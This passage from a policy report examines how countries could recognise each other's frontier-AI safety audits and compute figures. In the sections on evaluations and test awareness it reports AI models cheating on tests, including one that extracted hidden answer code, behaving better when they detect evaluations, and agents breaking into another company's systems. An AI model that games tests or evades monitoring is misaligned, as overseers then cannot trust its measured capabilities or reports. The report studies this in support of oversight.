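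B could answer more of its questions with this report than with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the report covers the developer's controls, its promises and part of its legal duties. But the law lets the developer choose its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a developer with high thresholds can pass easily. The law also does not require the auditor to test a model. The required audit covers only the section of the law on frameworks and transparency. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in another section, so a developer could pass the audit without having reported every incident it should have.

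B would also find it hard to judge the auditor. The developer chooses the auditor, and no public authority approves the choice in advance. The law requires "demonstrated competence" and experience with experts in the safety of frontier models, but not accreditation. B would not normally see the full report either. The developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report, from which it may remove trade secrets and security details, and even state officials are entitled only to a redacted version. The developer must keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards, so B could at least ask for it later.

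### California will approve auditors without requiring audits

California and New York rely on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and publish a report when they release a new model. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties from developers that do not comply (Governor of California, 2025). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Both bills at one point required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement. According to CSIS, it was in the first version of the RAISE Act, where it met fierce opposition, and California added it to SB 53 in July 2025 before dropping it. Under both final laws, developers only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

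In September 2026 California enacted two further laws about the auditors themselves. One of them, SB 813, began much closer to a certification scheme. In the early drafts reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), state-approved private organisations would have certified AI models as safe, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. The legislature dropped both ideas. The enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to write criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", along with procedures to suspend any that mislead the state, have conflicts of interest or suffer security lapses. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the law as a first-in-the-nation framework for independent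 assessment, which is fair but incomplete. California will vouch for the competence of auditors, as an accreditation body does, but designation does not amount to a state endorsement of any model, and developers do not yet have to hire a designated auditor.

The companion law, AB 1405, regulates a wider group of auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls that a developer needs to comply with California law must first register with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not evaluate their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held a responsible job at the developer in the area under audit. They must keep the evidence behind their conclusions for ten years. Their reports must also describe any material gaps in the evidence or access they had, which would be especially useful to a foreign regulator that could not visit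 the developer.

Registration is much weaker than accreditation. An auditor must list any accreditations it has but is not required to have any, and the state publishes a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

Lawyers disagree about how consistent these state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as "substantially harmonized" and a national standard in practice, while Levi and colleagues call the state laws an emerging patchwork. The laws do place similar duties on developers, but for recognition it matters more that only Illinois will require a developer to produce an auditor's report.

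### Washington has a one-page accord

The federal government has no equivalent law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord commits each company to four layers of control: monitoring its models in training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive their reports (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

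That sensibly describes how a company might supervise itself, but two companies could both honour it and produce audits with almost nothing in common. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor and no single testing method. The signatories promise to meet and develop standards, and they accept that the commitments may later be worth turning into law. Until they agree on standards, B could learn from an audit only what one auditor thought of one company's controls. The accord also doesn't require the company to show B the audit.

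CSIS reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American AI safety institute, has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. An executive order in June 2026 added a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government early access. These evaluations could in principle support a certificate of test results. But the White House declined to publish its evaluation framework, according to Fortune (2026), and a foreign government cannot judge what a pass means without knowing what was tested and how.

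A change may come in early 2027. A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### Korea and China supervise through their own ministries

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. Developers of models above a compute threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for responding to incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The Act encourages certification but doesn't require it. The government may support private certification schemes, and developers of AI for sensitive uses such as healthcare should try to obtain a certificate in advance. Large foreign developers without an office in Korea must appoint a representative there to handle their submissions to the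 ministry. Korea therefore supervises foreign developers itself, so a certificate from their home country would be of little use there.

China requires a form of approval before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The company carries out a security assessment, or hires another organisation to do it, and files the results with the internet regulator, which publishes lists of accepted services. Under a national standard, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000 of the model's answers must be acceptable. Many of the questions concern political content, discrimination and infringement of other people's rights.

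This is a test with a definite pass mark, which the American laws lack. However, a pass shows mainly that the service's answers meet Chinese content rules, and another country may care little about some of those rules or object to them. China has also adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, and certifiers that work there need government approval. So B might find a Chinese management system certificate easier to accept than a Chinese filing, though B would learn less about the model from it.

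### Where the certificates fail to match

| Regime | What is checked | By whom | Resulting document | Foreign assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | The system, sometimes with the provider's quality system | The provider or a notified body | Declaration, sometimes a certificate | Yes, under an agreement |
| EU, general-purpose models | The developer's legal duties | The Commission | No certificate | No recognition route |
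| California, SB 53 | Published framework and reports | The state | The developer's own publications | No assessor required |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Controls needed under state law, if anyone orders an audit | Registered auditors, some with state designation | Audit report | No rule against them |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published framework and reports | The state | The developer's own publications | No assessor required |
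| Illinois, SB 315 | Compliance with the framework and transparency duties | An auditor the developer hires | Signed report, redacted for publication | No rule against them |
| US federal accord | The company's controls | An auditor or evaluator the company chooses | No set format | Not addressed |
| South Korea | Risk management for the largest models | The science ministry | The developer's submission; voluntary certificates exist | Not addressed |
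| China | Mostly the content of answers | The provider or an organisation it hires, then the regulator | Entry on a public list | No recognition route |

Suppose A has copied the Illinois law, B has copied the EU's, and A's developer gives B's regulator a clean audit report. The regulator might ask fewer questions after reading it, but the report would have no legal effect in B, because B's law doesn't require an auditor's report. The regulator would still have to check that the developer met B's requirements, some of which A's auditor never considered. CSIS found that the EU's rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, whereas the American state laws focus on events that cause dozens of casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

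Recognition would be no easier in the other direction. A developer in B could comply with all of B's rules and still have no certificate to take to A, which would demand a signed audit report. A could accept B's Commission-style supervision as equivalent to its own audits, but it would then be judging B's whole regulatory system rather than a document.

The model in the example might be covered in only one of the two countries. Its training run used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk but below the 10^26 FLOP at which the Illinois law begins to apply. A's auditors would not be required to audit the developer on account of this model, while B would expect the full set of precautions.

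Despite these differences, CSIS found the same four duties in all nine frameworks it compared, which included state bills, the EU's code of practice and voluntary commitments by companies. The duties are to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and reduce them. Governments could build a common audit on these duties, but they would still have to agree on how to audit them and who may do it. Current law barely addresses either question.

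### Which laws count compliance elsewhere?

Several of these laws have clauses that accept compliance with other rules, but almost none of these clauses apply across national borders. One exception is Article 39 of the EU's Act, which covers high-risk systems. Within the United States, SB 53 lets California accept federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own, and AB 1405 treats California's licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their profession's standards.

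SB 813 has the most open wording. The state agency must, where practicable, accept audits and assessments prepared for "substantially similar requirements", and the bill does not limit these to American requirements. The clause concerns the requirements for designating auditors, so it might help a foreign audit firm show California that it is qualified, but it would not make a foreign audit of a developer count as compliance with SB 53.

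Illinois has the most detailed provision. Section 17 of its law lets a developer comply by meeting a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated. The federal rules must match or exceed the state's on incident reporting and independent audits, and must address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. A developer that chooses this route and then breaks the federal rules also breaks Illinois law. The White House accord probably would not qualify, because its four commitments do not include reporting incidents to the government.

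This is an equivalence clause like those in trade agreements, with its conditions set out in advance, but only federal requirements can qualify. A foreign audit could still count in Illinois indirectly, if Congress passed a law that required audits and accepted those done under a foreign regime, and Illinois designated that law. A developer with an acceptable foreign audit could then satisfy the state by complying with the federal law.

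## How can another country check a claim about safety practices?

If country B doubts a certificate of safety practices from country A, B's regulator, or someone it trusts, can read what the developer has published, test the model, or visit the company to inspect its records and talk to its staff. Each step needs more cooperation from the developer than the one before.

### From published documents to internal records

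The easiest method is to read what the developer has published, which can show whether its claims are consistent but not whether they are true. Anyone can compare a developer's safety framework with its reports on new models and notice, for example, that the developer promised a test that no report mentions. But Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation or shows whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

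B can also test the model through the interface that customers use. But if the model refuses to write malicious code, B cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill or a safeguard stopped it. The difference matters because users sometimes get around safeguards, and anyone who stole the model could remove them.

To check a safety claim, testers need a version of the model without its safeguards, which normally has to come from the developer. OpenAI gave Britain's AI safety institute versions with some protections lifted, and the institute sent back more than a dozen reports of vulnerabilities, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. Knowing how a product works also helps. The American institute, CAISI, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to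 build more secure AI systems* (2025), CAISI found two security flaws that it first thought were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with another attack, and the combination worked about half the time.

These arrangements are voluntary, and a developer can end them. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had previously worked together.

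None of these tests can show how the developer made its decisions, so someone has to see internal records. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has done this several times at Anthropic. In October 2025 METR reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It received an internal critique of the report, sample data from earlier tests and the evidence behind a decision that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm, in a checklist, the assumptions that the review depended on, so part of the review still relied on the company's own statements.

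A reviewer with this kind of access can reject a developer's reasoning. METR (2026) judged that one section of an Anthropic risk report, on the automation of AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey about how the company used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, question framing and other problems. B could not have discovered these problems by testing the model.

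Access is of limited use without enough time and people. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. Three outside researchers investigated and had six days on site in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Most governments have few people who could do such work, so they might learn less from a right to inspect than they expect.

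### Evaluators inside the company

An evaluator based inside a company can watch decisions being made instead of reconstructing them later. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company in this way, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised them "employee-like access". Amodei also said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

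The companies and the evaluators then argued over what this meant. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

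Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within narrow categories. METR can object to these in public without revealing what it had to remove. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

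Anthropic compares METR's presence at the company to that of the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that bank examiners have legal powers, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

The first result came three weeks later, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because publishing it could help other developers. METR disclosed the redactions and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations,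 so a government that read only the public version would have to rely on METR's judgement. A recognition agreement could improve on this by giving B's AI safety institute the full report in confidence.

OpenAI followed on 16 November, reaching agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

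Critics said this fell short of Altman's promise. Assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest.

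The blogger thezvi objects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is what country A certified. The projects may reveal more about the models than a compliance audit would, but country B could not use them to confirm A's certificate.

Interviews also depend on whether staff feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, their former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

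### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. As with the Common Criteria levels, a higher level does not mean a safer product, because a high-level audit could establish with great confidence that the safeguards are poor.

| Level | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can detect | Rough cost |
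|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months with several versions of one system, filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with deeper access to key systems, samples of logs, decision records and staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence, selective reporting of results, and practice that departs from policy in the areas examined | $1 million or more |
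| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to models, staff and decisions, and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Permanent, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied cryptography | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

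Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, though they were uncertain about both dates.

The certificate in the example needs at least AAL-2. At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. But the auditor cannot detect a gap between what the company's documents describe and what its staff do, and so cannot verify the claim that the developer followed its practices. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own evaluations and checks the records of its release decisions.

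An auditor can also assess one model correctly but misjudge the company's overall safety. The developer might run a more dangerous model internally, or loosen a filter after the audit. It might combine components that are safe separately but not together, or protect its public product well while leaving the model's files easy to steal. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

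METR's work inside Anthropic seems to fall between AAL-2 and AAL-3. METR has broad, continuing access, but AAL-3 would give the auditor authority to examine any system, including the architecture that Anthropic withholds. OpenAI's pilots are narrower, though they cover a few questions in more depth than an AAL-1 audit would.

### Which level would a friend need, and which a rival?

The levels differ mainly in how much dishonesty they can withstand, so B's choice depends on whom it suspects. If A is a close partner, B might accept AAL-2. B would then be assuming that the developer is not lying to its auditors, which A's authorities can make safer to assume by punishing false statements. B could also examine A's auditors at work, as the FDA did with European medicine inspectors.

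Fraud would remain possible, as the PIP case showed, so a careful partner might add some unannounced visits. Brundage and colleagues reserve these for AAL-4, but a partner could use them without adopting the rest of that level. Even if A is friendly, B would also want more assurance about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon than about one that writes advertisements.

A rival has to consider that A's government might help the developer deceive the rival, and AAL-3 would not be enough in that case. Brundage and colleagues write that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high, and a rival would have particular reason to doubt it if A had chosen all the auditors. Under AAL-4, audit teams are independently selected and can inspect buildings and interview staff at short notice. Brundage and colleagues call this level "treaty-grade" and suggest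 that it may be needed to verify cooperation between the United States and China on basic safety standards.

Under AAL-4, inspectors from a rival state would work next to some of A's most valuable industrial secrets, so A might refuse to let them in even if the developer had nothing to hide. Brundage and colleagues expect that such audits may require security clearances and staff from more than one country. Until the technical means exist, rivals can recognise each other's certificates only where they could check the claim themselves or where a false certificate would do little harm.

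### Do two institutes get the same answer?

Even honest testers can get different scores from the same model. If institutes in A and B would do so, B has a reason to repeat the test.

The AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore tried this in October and November 2024 by jointly testing Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, to which all three belong, describes the exercise in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The institutes used public tests of school mathematics (GSM8K) and reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), and their experts met every week. They knew that both tests had become too easy for leading models, but they wanted to study the process of joint testing, not the model.

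| | Singapore | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, % correct | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading, F1 score (%) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| Worked examples in the reading test | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning in the reading test | No | No | Yes |
| Instructions in the reading test | Basic | Basic | Detailed |

In mathematics, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, yet their first results differed by 6.5 points. After exchanging code and reading each other's transcripts, the institutes traced the difference to the limit on answer length and to how the software picked out the final answer. The gap between the Singapore and United States results then almost disappeared.

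The reading scores differed because the institutes had deliberately written different prompts. The American team spent extra time on instructions to bring out the model's best performance, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was more than nine points above Britain's. Neither score is wrong, but if a law had set a limit of 80 on some dangerous ability and testing had produced these same scores, the model would have passed in two countries and failed in the third.

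A score alone is therefore a poor basis for recognition. B should also ask for the settings, code and transcripts, which the three institutes used to find their error. Their task was easier than B's would be, because the model and the tests were public. An institute that measures a model's knowledge of weapons will want to keep its questions secret, sometimes even from allies.

The United States also ran a test in fourteen languages, and the model did much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili than in English. The network concluded that native speakers could help make such tests fairer. Countries therefore have good reason to do some of their own testing even if they trust A completely, since A may never have tested the model in their languages.

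In 2025 the network turned to AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. Singapore's institute led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain's led those on cybersecurity. As in 2024, the participants were more interested in method than in scores. Agents are harder to test consistently, because one early difference can change every later step. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that systems of several agents have many more sources of variation than single models.

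In February 2026 the network published a consensus on practices for automated evaluations, which software runs and scores. Shared practices should remove some accidental differences, much as the supporting documents for Common Criteria profiles do in software security. Governments would still need to agree on what a test is for before they could settle how hard a tester should try to bring out a dangerous ability.

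Some companies already advertise something close to mutual recognition. In February 2025, Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* announced that developers would be able to test a model once and share the results with the whole network of AI safety institutes. The announcement did not mention requiring the other institutes to accept them.

### One model, three scores

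A single tester can also get very different answers from the same data. METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June of that year. METR had access to a version without safeguards and to the model's raw reasoning. It tried to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the tasks are coding problems that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

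GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. The estimate rose to 71 hours when those attempts were left out, and to more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes.

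These estimates are also imprecise. The 95 per cent interval is 5 to 40 hours for the lowest estimate and 13 to 11,400 hours for the 71-hour estimate. One reason is that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

Suppose that A and B both require extra precautions for models with a time horizon above 24 hours. A counts cheating as failure and exempts the model, while B discards the attempts in which the model cheated and requires the precautions. A could argue that it is measuring whether the model can do the work it was given. B might reply that breaking into a test does not make a model less dangerous. The two countries would have to agree on a scoring rule before they could recognise each other's results, and they could not write that rule properly without knowing how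 the model would cheat.

METR still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems, based on the longer trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared with it. That seems reasonable, but it is an expert judgement based partly on the developer's own figures, and a foreign regulator would need to know this before relying on it.

### Models that recognise tests

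A model may behave better when it detects a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two models to avoid covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in o3 and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent in the other model. But OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warns that these results may be misleading, because models are getting better at recognising evaluations. Some of the improvement might disappear when a model does not detect a test.

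METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment too. METR found the model's open misbehaviour reassuring in one respect. OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggested that the company would also notice something worse. METR might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

Evaluators can try to address this problem by examining a model's internal computations for signs that it is holding back, which Brundage and colleagues include in AAL-2. They can also read the model's written reasoning, provided the developer has not trained it in ways that encourage it to hide its intentions there. A third method, which Apollo plans to use at OpenAI, is to search records of how the company's own staff have used the model, because these show its behavior during real work. All three methods need the developer's help, so B cannot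 solve the problem by buying access to the public product and writing better questions.

### When should a finding expire?

Developers change their products constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A new tool, a weaker filter or a different rule for choosing which model answers a query can make the system more dangerous, even if the model itself stays the same.

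METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports show that a finding may have to be limited to specific document versions and models. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report, and promised a further review if the public version contained changes that affected its opinion. Its separate review of Anthropic's wider risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and METR stated that the review did not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

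Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors check each part of a company as often as it changes. They suggest deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of the model's behaviour in between. Each finding would list the conditions under which it holds and would lapse automatically if a key condition failed.

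For recognition to work on these terms, B would have to learn of a lapse as soon as A did. A and B could keep a shared register showing whether each finding was still valid. The register would be simple to build, but B would depend on the developer or its monitoring software to report a lapse. A certificate that expired after a short, fixed period would be cruder but harder to abuse.

### Who pays the auditor?

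Companies usually pay for their own audits, which gives auditors a reason to avoid upsetting them. Anthropic will fund the work of Accenture, the consulting company it named as its first embedded evaluator. The two already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

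Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer would have to fund the audit. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. This would especially help B, because B could assess one supervisor in A instead of every audit firm that A's developers hire.

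A developer's control over access is a problem, as well as money. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR said that OpenAI had not made it change any conclusion and that both sides understood the review to be about confidentiality, but also that nobody should treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also give the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is normal for security flaws, which criminals could otherwise exploit, but it could leave B relying on a certificate that A's auditor already knows is doubtful.

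Evaluators with their own funding have some independence, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows that an outside group can study several rivals at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But all four companies took part voluntarily. If A's government assigned auditors and gave them a legal right of entry, they would no longer need the developer's goodwill. B would then have to ask how independent the auditors were of A's government, which may want its most successful AI company to keep selling abroad.

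## How is training compute counted for a certificate?

The other claim in country A's certificate is that the training run used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer calculates this total from other figures and has to decide which work to include, so two honest developers could do the same work and report different totals. The claim is therefore harder to recognise than it looks, even though it is a number and not a judgement about safety practices.

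### Why laws use compute, and where they set the threshold

Most frontier AI laws cover only the most capable models, so legislators need a way to identify them, preferably before release. They use training compute because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that compute combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. Developers can make this estimate before training starts, when there is no model to test yet, because they have to reserve the chips in advance.

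| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Other conditions | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10^23 | Generates language, or images or video from text | Technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU, models with "systemic risk" | 10^25 | None, and the Commission can add models below the threshold | Notice to the Commission, risk assessment, security, incident reports |
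| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | Published framework and reports |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Published framework and reports |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | Published framework, and a yearly audit from 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 | How advanced the system is and how much harm it could do | Risk management, with results sent to the science ministry |

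In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will, so the duty can arise before training ends or even begins. The notice must give the compute estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by restricting access to a model or fining its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

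The EU presumes that a model above its compute threshold is among the most capable. The developer can try to rebut this with evidence such as test scores, but cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage the risk. The duties apply while the Commission considers the developer's arguments.

The American figure of 10^26 FLOP comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which has since been revoked. Illinois also applies revenue tests, so it would not require a start-up with low revenue to hire an auditor, even if the start-up trained a model above that figure.

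### Two ways to calculate the total

A developer can count from the model or from the chips.

To count from the model, it needs the number of parameters, which are the values that a model learns in training, and the number of tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that it learns from. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, called a forward pass. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to adjust the parameters to make the prediction better. This takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP per parameter, because the software has to trace the error back through the model's intermediate results as well as to the parameters themselves. The total is about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

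C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters used per token, and D is the number of training tokens. The formula leaves out the compute used to compare tokens with each other, which is small for short passages but grows with their length.

To count from the chips, the developer multiplies their number by the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved:

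C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s and U the utilisation. Utilisation is always well below 100 per cent in large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If the number or type of chips changes during training, the developer can calculate the compute for each period separately and add the results.

Certifiers must take care not to confuse this total with a speed in FLOP/s, as even CSIS does when it describes the legal thresholds.

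### DeepSeek-V3, counted both ways

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published enough about one of its models, in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024), for anyone to try both methods. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting from the model gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

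DeepSeek also reported 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. It has slower connections to other chips but the same peak speed at 16-bit precision, about 989 trillion FLOP/s. The reported hours come to about 1.0 × 10^10 seconds. If the chips had run at that peak throughout, they would have done:

(1.0 × 10^10) × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP

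The total calculated from the model is about 33 per cent of this, so the two methods agree if the chips achieved about a third of their 16-bit peak. That is plausible for a large run, but it is an inference, because the technical report gives no overall utilisation figure that a certifier could put into the formula.

A comparison like this can expose serious mistakes. The European Commission gives the 6 × P × D formula for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, and so defines P as the total number of parameters. Applying that definition to DeepSeek-V3 gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU threshold. But that is six times what the chips could have done at their 16-bit peak, and about three times what they could have done at their peak in 8-bit precision, which DeepSeek used for much of the arithmetic.

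The chip method can also give a wrong count, because it depends on the utilisation assumed. The Commission's worked examples assume 50 per cent. For DeepSeek-V3, that would give 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP, about one and a half times the count from the model. Auditors should therefore ask for measured utilisation instead of accepting a standard value.

The agreement shows that DeepSeek's figures are consistent, but not that they are true. If the company had used twice as many tokens and chip-hours as it reported, the calculation would still have given 33 per cent. A certifier needs evidence from outside the calculation to rule that out.

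The agreement also doesn't show that the figures are complete. DeepSeek multiplied its chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get a training cost of $5.576 million, which many people then quoted as the cost of creating the model. The technical report states that this figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips. The compute total omits the earlier research and experiments too, though the counting rules might not require a certifier to include them.

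### What belongs in the total?

For models that may pose systemic risk, the Commission wants developers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. It counts every operation equally, whether 8-bit or 16-bit. A country that gave 8-bit operations half the weight would get a much lower total for a model like DeepSeek-V3.

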